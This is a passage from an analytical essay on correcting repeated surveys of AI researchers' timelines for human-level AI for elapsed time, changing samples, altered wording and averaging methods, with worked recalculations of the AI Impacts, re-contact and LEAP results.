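Researchers' forecasts differ widely. In the 2023 survey answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, while the 15th percentile was 0% and the 85th was 50%. If ten years passed without HLMI, conditioning the average forecast on that would give someone at the 85th percentile half the weight of someone at the 15th. A shorter gap would change the weights less, but few answers covered one. The survey asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, or for the dates by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, so the probability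 for the first few years comes mostly from the curve the analysts fitted.

Readers of a survey often have only the published average. Conditioning that average usually overstates the shift due to elapsed time, and so overstates any revision towards earlier dates.

### When the limit on delay survives averaging

If a forecaster's hazard never falls, the fact that AI has not yet arrived moves their forecast date later by at most the time elapsed. The same limit holds for a group if no member's hazard ever falls and each forecast is conditioned on non-arrival before averaging. Each member's probability of arrival within the next u years is then at least as high as it was originally, so the average is too. For example, if the group's median was originally 16 years away, it is still at most 16 years away.

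A group forecast can break the limit if one member has a falling hazard. Suppose two people each have a median of 20 years. One has a constant hazard, and the other has the survival curve 20/(20 + t), which gives the falling hazard from the previous section. After five years without the event, the average of their conditioned forecasts has a median almost 22 years away. The group's median date has moved 6.9 years later in five years, although neither person changed their mind.

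The limit doesn't hold for the conditioned average, as the 29-year shift showed. Steeply rising hazards in the individual forecasts don't guarantee that it will hold. *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* shows that certain mixtures have a hazard that eventually falls, even when every component's hazard rises very rapidly.

For the surveys of AI researchers, there is an easy check, though not a very reliable one. Analysts have usually fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. The hazard of a gamma distribution never falls if its shape parameter is 1 or more, and always falls if it is less than 1. But the gamma curve cannot rise and then fall, and it always reaches 100%. A respondent who gives "never" any probability must have a hazard that eventually falls, which the fitted curve may hide. (For the group median, all that matters is each person's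 probability of arrival within the original median waiting time, so a small chance of "never" need not break the limit.)

### Different people answering

Even with the right baseline, the remainder can include movement that doesn't come from anyone changing their mind, such as movement caused by turnover in the sample. Suppose a survey population contains equal numbers of early and late forecasters, like the two above. Five years later, nobody has changed their view, but the new sample is 60% early forecasters. The average median is now 11 years away instead of 16, so it falls in year 16, as it did at the start. A reader who corrected for elapsed time would find a five-year revision towards earlier arrival that no individual had made.

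The mix of respondents plausibly affects a group's forecast. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave timelines about half as long as those who had studied in North America, although the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The mix also changes on forecasting websites, as it did when new forecasters joined the Metaculus AGI questions in April 2022.

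The remedy is to compare matched respondents, but this shrinks the sample. In the 2019 re-contact study, 84 of the 352 respondents from 2016 replied, and only 49 of those replies could be used. People who answer a second survey may also differ from those who ignore it. A matched sample also excludes newcomers, so it would miss a real change in the field's opinion if that change came from younger researchers entering with different views.

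### A changed question or condition

Small changes in wording can shift a forecast more than several years of elapsed time. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for the nearly identical FAOL. Respondents who give years for fixed probabilities also report much earlier dates than those who give probabilities for fixed years, so the average may change if the share of respondents given each form changes between surveys.

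Changing the conditions attached to a forecast has a similar effect. Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume undisrupted science. Without that instruction, they should also allow for wars and other disasters that could delay the technology, and might give a later date without having changed their minds about AI.

Sometimes a change in wording has a known direction, so the answers can still bound the revision. The 2016 survey asked when various milestones would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could reach them in less than a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when they would be "achieved and made public", which can't happen before they are feasible. If the 2019 forecasts are earlier than the 2016 ones despite the stricter wording, opinion must have moved earlier. For an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, the median date moved from 2059 to 2034. The stricter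 wording and the elapsed time would both have pushed it later, so the revision between the two samples was at least 25 years.

*Forecasting AI Progress* says that in such cases "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed", but this is too strong when the forecasts come from two different samples of researchers. The bound is one-sided, since a later date under the stricter wording could result from the wording alone. It also assumes that people answer the two questions in a logically consistent way, and the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is a reason to doubt that they always do.

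The safest way to keep the forecasts comparable is to keep the old wording, at least for a random part of the sample. However, any faults in the old question then remain, and fewer people are left to answer a better one.

### A changed averaging method

The original team averaged the 2016 survey respondents' probabilities and got a median date of 2061 for HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* analyzed the same answers by taking the median of the fitted curves' parameters and got 2058. This three-year difference is about as long as the interval between that survey and the next one. Comparing an old date from one method with a new date from the other would include this difference in the apparent revision.

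Adamczewski tested several methodological choices on the 2023 answers. Taking the median of the probabilities instead of averaging them gives a more concentrated curve, with later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. The 50% date for HLMI hardly changes, so a change of method affects comparisons of 10% dates more than comparisons of 50% dates. How the results are presented can matter even more. Adamczewski's preferred headline figure, which also combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, has a 50% date of 2073, compared with the 2047 usually quoted from the same survey.

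The curve-fitting made little difference to the aggregate, but it could matter more to the correction for elapsed time. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through all three points. When it fits badly, it tends to match two of them and miss the 10% or 90% answer. The 10% answer is often the best evidence of what a respondent thought about the years that have since passed.

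The solution is to re-analyze every round with one method. This requires everyone's original answers, and the recalculated dates will no longer match the published ones. Adamczewski's open-source code makes the work much easier, since the earlier analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Using one method makes the rounds comparable but does not show that the method is right, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. A careful comparison would report whether the revision goes in the same direction with the median and the mean.

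### When people disagree about whether it has happened

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees the event has not happened, which is no longer true for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from Australian specialists. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither executive gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Even a single benchmark left room for argument, because Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

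Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can't condition on its non-arrival, so a survey team has to decide how to count their answer. Suppose 20% of respondents say that AGI already exists, and the rest all have a constant hazard and a median of 20 years. If the team counts the 20% as certain of arrival, the group median is less than 14 years away. If it drops them, the median is 20 years away. Dropping them also removes the people most likely to have expected an early date, so the change in respondents also affects the comparison with the previous round.

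Some of this disagreement is about what systems can do, and some is about what "AGI" means. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes AGI as a once technical term whose meaning has drifted. If people always meant different things by it, the old average combined forecasts of different events, and we can't update them all on the single observation that AGI hasn't arrived. HLMI leaves less room for this dispute because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

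But HLMI is defined by feasibility, which nobody observes directly. *Forecasting AI Progress* noted in 2022 that AI might already be able to meet some of its milestones, such as writing a good history essay, without anyone having tested this. A forecaster then knows only that nobody has demonstrated the event. This should remove only some of the probability on the elapsed years, because the event may have happened unnoticed. The median then moves later, but by less than the full elapsed-time shift.

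A reader can handle a disputed arrival by calculating the revision twice, once assuming the event has happened and once assuming it has not. If it has happened, there is no future date left to revise, and the old forecast can only be scored against the arrival date. The alternative is to settle the criterion in advance. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, proposed ten tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. A list like this makes it much easier to check whether the event has yet to happen, but forecasts of when AI will meet that standard are not quite forecasts of AGI.

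## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

The three AI Impacts surveys are well suited to testing the correction for elapsed time, because the questions hardly changed and the survey team has published two points on each averaged curve. Two things complicate the test: the respondents change each time, and the 2016 dates are based on a few hundred answers.

### How the surveys arrive at a date

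In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, a somewhat higher response rate than the later surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts shared its address list with another survey, so it wrote to only a random half of the researchers, and 738 responded (17%). The 2023 survey added four more publication venues and reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people responded (15%). Its invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it.

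Chance decided which questions each person saw. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Chance also decided the form of the question: half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and half gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). (The 40 was a mistake in an early survey, and the team has kept it for consistency.)

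Both forms count years from the day of the survey. Many people answer in round numbers, and someone who says "20 years" in every survey moves their date later by the time that has passed. Among the 2023 respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. If such answers are partly habit, the forecast dates move later from one survey to the next, which hides some of any shortening in timelines.

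From the average of everyone's fitted gamma curves, Grace and colleagues give these results for the three rounds, with the number of responses in brackets:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% date | 2025 (259) | 2029 (461) | 2027 (1,714) |
| HLMI, 50% date | 2061 (259) | 2060 (461) | 2047 (1,714) |
| FAOL, 10% date | 2036 (97) | 2050 (202) | 2037 (774) |
| FAOL, 50% date | 2138 (97) | 2164 (202) | 2116 (774) |

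The 2016 counts include answers that the team would later have removed as invalid. The journal version of the paper gives the 2016 survey's FAOL date as 2136 instead of 2138.

### HLMI from 2016 to 2022

Grace and colleagues compare these dates without correcting for the years between surveys. The correction below is a new calculation from their published table.

The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Only one gamma curve passes through both points. It has a shape of 1.23 and a scale of 49 years, and it gives arrival by 2022 a probability of 6.3%. Six years without HLMI therefore move the two dates as follows:

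- The 50% date moves to where the old curve reaches (1 + 0.063)/2, or 53.1%. That is 2064.7.
- The 10% date moves to where the old curve reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.063, or 15.6%. That is 2029.4.

The 2022 survey gave a 50% date of 2060, nearly five years earlier than the old forecast conditioned on non-arrival by 2022. Timelines had therefore shortened modestly, even though the 50% date appeared unchanged. The 10% date moved from 2025 to 2029, but non-arrival accounts for all of that shift, so it isn't evidence of growing skepticism about early arrival.

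The choice of curve makes little difference. A Weibull curve through the same two points gives 2064.6 and 2029.6. A lognormal curve, which has a longer tail, gives 2065.0 and 2028.2.

A more important problem is that this method conditions the average forecast, while a repeated survey should be compared with the average of the individually conditioned forecasts, for the reasons in the previous section. The difference can be large. Suppose the 2016 sample consisted of five equal groups, with medians of 18, 33, 48, 70 and 125 years, and that each person's forecast followed a gamma curve of shape 1.5. That shape puts the 50% date about four times as far away as the 10% date, as the median answers did in both forms of the 2023 question. Averaging the five curves gives almost exactly the published dates of 2025 and 2061. Conditioning that average on six years without HLMI moves the 50% date nearly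 four years later, much as before. Conditioning each group separately moves it only about two years, because those who expected HLMI soonest keep their full weight in the average.

On that baseline, researchers revised their 50% date by about three years between 2016 and 2022, not five. The 10% date is still 2028 or 2029, so the finding that it hardly moved does not depend on the order.

The individual answers would allow a better estimate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to an anonymized dataset of all responses, and the journal article has a public data page. With the 2022 answers, an analyst could condition each person's curve and then average the results, but the correction from 2022 to 2023 is less than a year by any method. The 2016 answers would be far more useful, and they must still exist, because *Forecasting AI Progress* reanalyzed them. They would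 still leave some doubt, because few answers covered the first six years.

### All the dates, with and without a curve

The next table applies the same steps to every pair of dates. Its last column uses only the limits on the elapsed-time shift that don't depend on the choice of curve. The shift is at least zero and, if no respondent's hazard falls over time, at most the full time between surveys.

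| Forecast | Published change | Conditioned old date | Genuine revision | Range without a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI 50%, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 2064.7 | 4.7 years earlier | 1 to 7 earlier |
| HLMI 10%, 2016 to 2022 | 2025 to 2029 | 2029.4 | 0.4 earlier | 2 earlier to 4 later |
| HLMI 50%, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 2060.6 | 13.6 earlier | 13 to 14 earlier |
| HLMI 10%, 2022 to 2023 | 2029 to 2027 | 2029.7 | 2.7 earlier | 2 to 3 earlier |
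| FAOL 50%, 2016 to 2022 | 2138 to 2164 | 2143.1 | 20.9 later | 20 to 26 later |
| FAOL 10%, 2016 to 2022 | 2036 to 2050 | 2041.4 | 8.6 later | 8 to 14 later |
| FAOL 50%, 2022 to 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | 2164.3 | 48.3 earlier | 48 to 49 earlier |
| FAOL 10%, 2022 to 2023 | 2050 to 2037 | 2050.4 | 13.4 earlier | 13 to 14 earlier |

The published dates are whole years, and the decimals are included only to make the sums work. The last two surveys were about fourteen months apart, not twelve, which adds a month or two to the shifts and the upper limits.

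The estimated 2023 revisions depend little on the gamma fit. Even without the fit's assumptions, the HLMI median moved at least 13 years earlier and the FAOL median at least 48. For HLMI between 2016 and 2022, the range without a curve is one to seven years, so a more precise estimate depends mostly on the fit.

Elapsed time cannot plausibly explain all of the lengthening in FAOL forecasts before 2022, although the gamma curve may understate its effect. Adamczewski recalculated the averaged 2023 FAOL curve and found that it reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but 80% only in 2843. No gamma curve through the early points has a tail that long. If the 2016 average had such a tail, six years of non-arrival could have moved its median by more than six years. But even a ten-year shift would leave a revision of 16 years toward later arrival.

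Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' answers to two nearly identical questions moved in opposite directions. They seemed to expect machines to do every task slightly sooner, but every occupation two decades later. It is hard to think of anything they could have learned about AI that would justify both changes.

### Why 13 years and 48 years are the same size

Comparing median dates exaggerates changes between forecasts where the probability curve is flat, because a small change in probability there shifts the date by many years. It is fairer to compare the probabilities that the two forecasts give for reaching the milestone by the new median date, after conditioning the old forecast on the milestone not having been reached by the time of the new survey. The new forecast's probability is 50% by definition.

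| Forecast | Old probability of arrival by the new median date | Change | Rough sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 to 2022 | 46% | up 4 points | ±6 |
| HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 35% | up 15 points | ±4 |
| FAOL, 2016 to 2022 | 56% | down 6 points | ±10 |
| FAOL, 2022 to 2023 | 35% | up 15 points | ±6 |

These figures come from the same gamma fits. The 95% margins of sampling error assume that individual probabilities for a given date have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. That value is a guess, but a reasonable one for answers this polarized. In Adamczewski's analysis, the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty.

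In 2023, both forecasts gained about 15 points of probability at their new median dates. The shift is also similar when measured by the years remaining until the median date, which doesn't require a probability curve. Those fell from 38 to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL, a little over a third in each case. The 48-year fall in the FAOL median is therefore proportionally no larger than the 13-year fall for HLMI. Each survey put the two questions to different random groups, so their agreement is decent evidence of a real change.

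The earlier conflict between the two questions mostly disappears too. A gain of four points and a loss of six are both within the margins of error, and the FAOL comparison is between groups of 97 and 202 people. The samples are too small to show that researchers' views moved in either direction between 2016 and 2022, even though the dates suggest a small shortening of timelines on one question and a large lengthening on the other.

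Grace and colleagues formally tested the change only between the later pair of surveys. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers, on the respondents who had received fixed probabilities. The 50% point for HLMI was 12.5 years closer in 2023 (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4), and the 50% point for FAOL was 37.5 years closer (95% interval 13 to 62). These are differences in years remaining, so about a year of each is due to elapsed time. Both intervals remain well above zero after subtracting that year.

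The same test on the 2016 and 2022 answers would be much less precise. If the answers were about as spread out in 2016, the margin for HLMI would be around seven years instead of five, and the test would not reliably detect a revision of three to five years.

### Other explanations for the fall in 2023

The 2023 survey recruited from six venues instead of two, but this change explains at most about an eighth of the fall in the 50% date for FAOL. Of the 2023 participants, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original two venues, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions closely matched those of the full sample. On FAOL, the 50% dates for researchers from the original venues and for the other participants differed by about six years.

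The regional mix could also have changed. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region the paper reports. The 2022 sample also included this group and showed the same regional difference. Even if it had included none of them, their arrival in 2023 would account for roughly four of the 13 years.

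There probably weren't enough new respondents already convinced that HLMI was near to explain the rise, though the publicity around ChatGPT may have drawn some in. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If all of them were newcomers who were certain it would come by 2047, and they replaced people who gave it the old average of 35%, the average would rise by five points, a third of the actual rise. Biases present in both surveys matter even less. For example, researchers in industry were underrepresented in 2023, but if this was also true in 2022, it would affect both dates.

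Framing strongly affects the level of the forecast. In 2023, the median for HLMI was 34 years away among respondents given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities. That gap is larger than the whole fall from 2022, but Grace and colleagues assign the two forms evenly and at random in every round, so it should largely cancel out when rounds are compared. They also point out that even 34 years is less than the 37 they calculated for 2022 with both forms combined. In dates, that is 2057 rather than 2060. Using only the fixed-years result for 2023 would therefore shrink the fall to an unremarkable size but not eliminate it.

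The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, raises a similar worry about what any of these dates mean. If respondents' answers about when machines will match human workers differ by about 70 years between the two questions, a reader might doubt that they had a definite view to revise. That is a good reason to distrust 2047 as a prediction, but a weaker reason to distrust the change between surveys, because the surveys can still show a change in views if their flaws stayed the same.

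In 2022 the team replaced answers of "never" with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. The new rule can only make the 2023 forecast later, so it can't have caused the forecast to move earlier. The team also found that the exact number substituted made no difference.

Changes in question order are harder to rule out. AI Impacts mentions some changes to the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and one suspected cause of the gap between HLMI and FAOL is that earlier questions influence later answers. To produce the 2023 pattern, the changes would have to shift both forecasts by the same proportion, which seems unlikely but is possible.

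The remaining explanation is a change in what researchers believed. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, other companies released rivals, and two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of AI. The surveys can't separate the effect of these systems from the effect of the alarm about them, but both count as genuine revision.

### The narrow tasks

The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do particular things, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Each person gets four of these tasks. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of 1.0 year earlier. (The paper gives a standard error of 0.18 years, but its standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks implies 0.35. The average is nearly three standard errors from zero even so.)

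Elapsed time matters more for the task forecasts than for HLMI because most of the dates are close. Respondents in 2023 put all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. When an event is that near, a forecaster has usually given the coming year substantial probability, so if the year passes without the event, the median date moves later by months. With a constant hazard, it moves by the full fourteen months between surveys. The average revision for the tasks was therefore between one year and a little over two. That is a substantial change for dates less than ten years away, though probably a proportionally smaller one than for HLMI.

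For some of the 11 tasks whose forecasts moved later, the shift may not reflect any loss of confidence, because a forecaster whose views had not changed could have reported a delay of up to fourteen months.

The comparison with 2016 is even more misleading. Grace and colleagues report that for 18 tasks from that survey, predictions moved earlier for 3 and later for 15. Elapsed time alone could account for all 15 delays, so they do not establish that researchers had become more pessimistic about narrow abilities while becoming more optimistic about HLMI. After six or seven years, even an unchanged forecast for a task expected soon should have moved several years later. A task that the 2016 respondents expected by 2021 had to get a later date in 2022, because nobody can answer with a negative number of years. To determine whether elapsed time explains all the delays, an analyst would need the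 size of each delay and the 2016 probabilities for that task.

The team's tests on individual tasks also depend on what counts as no change. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, seven of the 32 tasks were significantly closer in 2023 at the 5% level. The tests treat an equal number of years remaining as no change, which suits a constant hazard. With a steeply rising hazard, a respondent whose view had not changed would report about one year fewer remaining. Against that stricter standard, only writing a *New York Times* bestseller is clearly closer. It had come about six years closer, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.7 years.

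AI may also have been able to do some of the tasks already, since the survey team kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not it thought AI had achieved it. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) tried to determine which milestones had become feasible by February 2023, which required a separate judgment about each. A commenter on the piece sharply criticized the 2022 answers, saying that respondents had put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, as well as at least one that AI had clearly reached already.

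If a task is already feasible, the right answer is zero years, and a respondent who answers five either doesn't know about the latest systems or reads the task more strictly than intended. When respondents who didn't know about these systems learn of them, their forecast dates move earlier, even though they have learned only about present capabilities. This may explain some of the average one-year shift in 2023, since ChatGPT made it much harder to overlook what language models could do.

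Some of the change in the HLMI forecast may also come from researchers learning what AI can already do. A researcher who discovers that AI can write a decent history essay might well move their other forecasts earlier. This revision is sensible, but some of the evidence for it was available before the 2022 survey.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 its FAQ described the results as "coming soon". A gamma curve through the 2023 dates provides a baseline for them. It gives HLMI a 2.4% chance of arriving in the first year, so if researchers have not revised their average forecast, its median after a year without HLMI would be close to 2048. If the median is 2047 again, they will have moved the forecast slightly earlier, by a few months at most.

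At the end of 2026, the same calculation gives a 50% date near 2050 and a 10% date near 2030, each three years later than the published date. Quoting 2047 as the current view of AI researchers therefore leaves out the shift that the surveyed researchers would have made if they had learned nothing since except that HLMI had not arrived.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, has started a different series. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes its first survey, which collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The 2030 date is 17 years earlier than the 2047 forecast from a year before, but there is no reason to think that these respondents would have said 2047 in 2023. They were volunteers, whom Epoch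 AI describes, in what it admits is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

A second round of the AI Digest survey would allow a proper comparison if similar people answered. Its headline figure is the median of individual dates rather than a point on an averaged curve, so correcting for elapsed time is simpler. If nobody's forecast has a hazard rate that falls over time, a year without HLMI moves each person's date later by at most a year, and the median also moves by at most a year. A group that hadn't revised its forecasts would therefore give a median of 2030 or 2031.

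The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, which is close to 2047 mostly by coincidence. The panelists predict when a majority of them will agree that AGI exists, under a definition that leaves out physical work. Their dates also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, so their unconditional median would be later.

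## Studies that asked the same people twice

Two projects have avoided the problem of changing samples by asking the same forecasters again. One found a 14-year shift toward later arrival, but the group was so small that this could easily be chance. The other, with a group about five times as large, found a modest rise in how much people expect AI to change society.

### What matching removes

Besides removing the effect of turnover, a matched comparison removes much of the noise caused by disagreement among researchers. If answers have a standard deviation σ and a person's first and second answers have a correlation r, the average change among n matched people has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r)/n, compared with 2σ²/n for two separate samples of n people each. So 49 matched respondents give the same precision as two separate samples of 98 people each if r is 0.5, or 245 each if r is 0.8.

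The benefit of asking the same people twice depends on their answering consistently, and many answers about AI timelines are improvised. Someone might say 30 years in one survey and 50 in the next without having changed their mind. These errors mostly cancel in a group average, but they make individuals look as if they have revised their forecasts. People whose first answer was unusually early will also tend to give a later one the second time, even if their views haven't changed.

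A third round would help to separate genuine revision from noise. If someone's view is fixed and their answers scatter around it, a rise tends to be followed by a fall, and successive changes have a correlation of −1/2. When a consistent forecaster revises the probability of an event, successive revisions are uncorrelated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests only that surveying the same panel again may help to make this distinction.

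### The 2016 respondents in 2019

In autumn 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* contacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier HLMI forecasts. All 49 saw the same definition and question format as in 2016, with 27 giving years for fixed probabilities and 22 giving probabilities for fixed years. The two rounds were about 3.35 years apart.

The group's median date moved from 2062 to 2076. The 10% date moved from 2037 to 2042, and the 90% date from 2105 to 2134.

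Elapsed time explains little of the change in the median. The group's 2016 curve has a rising hazard, so non-arrival can account for at most 3.35 years of the 14-year change. The curve itself implies a much smaller effect. It gives HLMI only a 0.6% chance of arriving by 2025, so conditioning on non-arrival by 2019 moves the median at most to the date by which the curve originally gave a 50.3% chance, about 0.2 years later. But the early part of the curve is hard to believe, because the 22 people who gave probabilities had put an average of 9% on arrival within ten years. The 3.35-year limit is safer and leaves a genuine revision of at least ten years toward later arrival.

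The revision is also large when measured in probability. The chance of HLMI by 2076 fell from 69% on the 2016 curve to 50% on the 2019 curve.

#### How the team combined the answers

The curve's odd early part comes from the median-parameters method. Each person's fitted gamma curve has a shape parameter and a scale parameter. The team took the median of each parameter separately and drew the gamma curve with those two values. They had originally planned to average the probabilities, as in the 2016 survey, but switched because earlier research had found that the median-parameters method gave more accurate forecasts and was less sensitive to outliers.

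The two medians can come from different people, so the resulting curve may not resemble anyone's forecast. For example, three respondents might have shapes of 1, 2 and 5 and scales of 100, 15 and 20 years, respectively. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape times its scale, so their average waits are 100, 30 and 100 years. The combined curve has the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 20 years, which gives an average wait of 40 years. The method also tends to produce a steep curve with thin tails, which is a problem when the correction for elapsed time depends on the earliest part of the forecast.

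#### Whether chance could explain it

The team tested the change with randomization inference, which shuffles the answers between the two years many times and counts how often the shuffled curves are at least as far apart as the real ones. It used two measures of distance. The Wasserstein metric, which is the area between the curves, was 6.5 years from 2019 to 2080. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap, was 18.7 percentage points. Shuffling produced distances at least this large about 10% of the time on the first measure and 11% on the second, so neither result is significant at the usual 5% level.

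These tests treat an identical curve as "no change", but the right comparison is with the old forecast conditioned on the event not having happened yet. That would matter for an event expected soon, but here conditioning changes the old forecast so little that it makes little difference.

A sample of 49 people is too small to establish whether respondents changed their views, even when the apparent change is 14 years, so a result of 10% doesn't show that their views stayed the same.

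#### Two halves that disagree

Almost all of the change came from the people who gave probabilities. The table's conditioned baseline for this half is interpolated between their average answers, assuming they had put a 2% probability on the elapsed years.

| Time from the survey | Average in 2016 | Expected in 2019 without revision | Average in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 11% | 5% |
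| 20 years | 21% | 23% | 11% |
| 40 years | 42% | 44% | 25% |

The expected answers rise slightly because the 2016 averages imply a rising hazard, but the actual answers fell by nearly 50%. The team also ran a signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. They adjusted the test because each person gave three answers. The p-value was 0.026 for this half and 0.86 for the other. Doubling the smaller p-value to correct for running two tests raises it to just over 0.05.

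The people who gave years show no such shift. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists their median answers in 2016 as 17, 47 and 97 years for the three probabilities, and in 2019 as 20, 40 and 100. Few people would answer "47 years". Each of the 2016 figures is three short of a round number, so the team had probably subtracted three years to count both sets from 2019. If so, the typical answers in 2016 were 20, 50 and 100 years. The median for the 50% date then moved seven years earlier, from 2066 to 2059, while the other two answers stayed at exactly 20 and 100 years and their dates moved three years later. That looks more like habit than like a considered forecast. (Averages are no use for this half. The mean answer for the 90% date fell from 11,315 years to 625, which must reflect a handful of enormous answers.)

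The question forms were assigned at random, so if researchers really had become more skeptical, both halves should show it. Rounding could hide a small change in the fixed-probability answers, but probably not one large enough to halve the other group's probabilities. The 14-year shift is therefore weak evidence that these researchers changed their minds.

#### Who came back

Among those who replied in 2019, 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Researchers who studied in Asia usually give earlier dates, so the people who replied again may have expected HLMI later than the rest from the start. The matched group's 2016 median was indeed 2062, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample by the same method. Comparing the 2019 panel with the full 2016 sample would show a delay of 18 years, four of which come from the change in who was counted.

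Matching removes those four years. It can't show whether the 303 people left out would have moved by 14 years, or at all.

### The fresh sample from the same survey

The team also invited 2,652 researchers who published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 289 of them gave usable HLMI forecasts. Their median date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample. The largest gap between the two curves was about four percentage points, and shuffling produced gaps at least that large about 65% of the time.

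Elapsed time alone could produce a two-year delay over 3.35 years. If the 2016 curve is right about the early years, though, elapsed time explains at most 0.7 years of the delay. The remaining 1.3 years is too small to interpret, particularly since the definition had also changed. The new respondents forecast "human-level" machine intelligence, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. HLMI as defined in 2016 requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The easier target should have brought the date forward, but respondents were also no longer told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, which should have pushed it back. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the apparent stability could hide a revision in either direction.

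One of the survey's short-range milestones shows a similar delay. In 2016 the median date for AI to outperform the best humans at the video game Angry Birds was 2020.6, and in 2019 it was 2022.8. The later date need not reflect fading confidence, because an unchanged forecast would also have moved, to about 2024 with a constant hazard or to 2021.8 with a steadily rising one. The 2019 median falls between these two dates, even though the 2019 question asked when AI would publicly achieve the milestone and the 2016 question asked only when it would be feasible.

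### A larger panel and a fixed year

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger attempt to follow the same people, known as LEAP. Every month, 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations answer a new survey, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. It had asked panelists in mid-2025 how high AI's impact would rank by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and a panelist's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

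According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The mean expected level changed as follows:

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

#### The baseline for a fixed year

This question needs a different correction, because the year stays at 2040 and the probability moves. The baseline is the conditioned old forecast's probability for 2040, which is never higher than the original one. The deadline has not moved, but some of the chances to meet it have gone. Elapsed time can therefore lower the answer to a question about a fixed year but can't raise it. (A question about "the next 15 years" is different, because its deadline moves too. With a rising hazard, an unchanged forecaster should give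 a higher answer each time.)

The same reasoning applies to the impact scale if AI's impact never falls back from a level it has reached. Reaching each level is then an event with an arrival date. The expected level rises and falls with the probabilities of these events, so nine months in which none of them happens can only lower it. The reduction would be only about 0.03 levels even if the experts had spread their probabilities evenly over the years to 2040. The experts' genuine revision is therefore between 0.20 and about 0.23 levels toward greater impact.

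#### Noise and drop-out in LEAP

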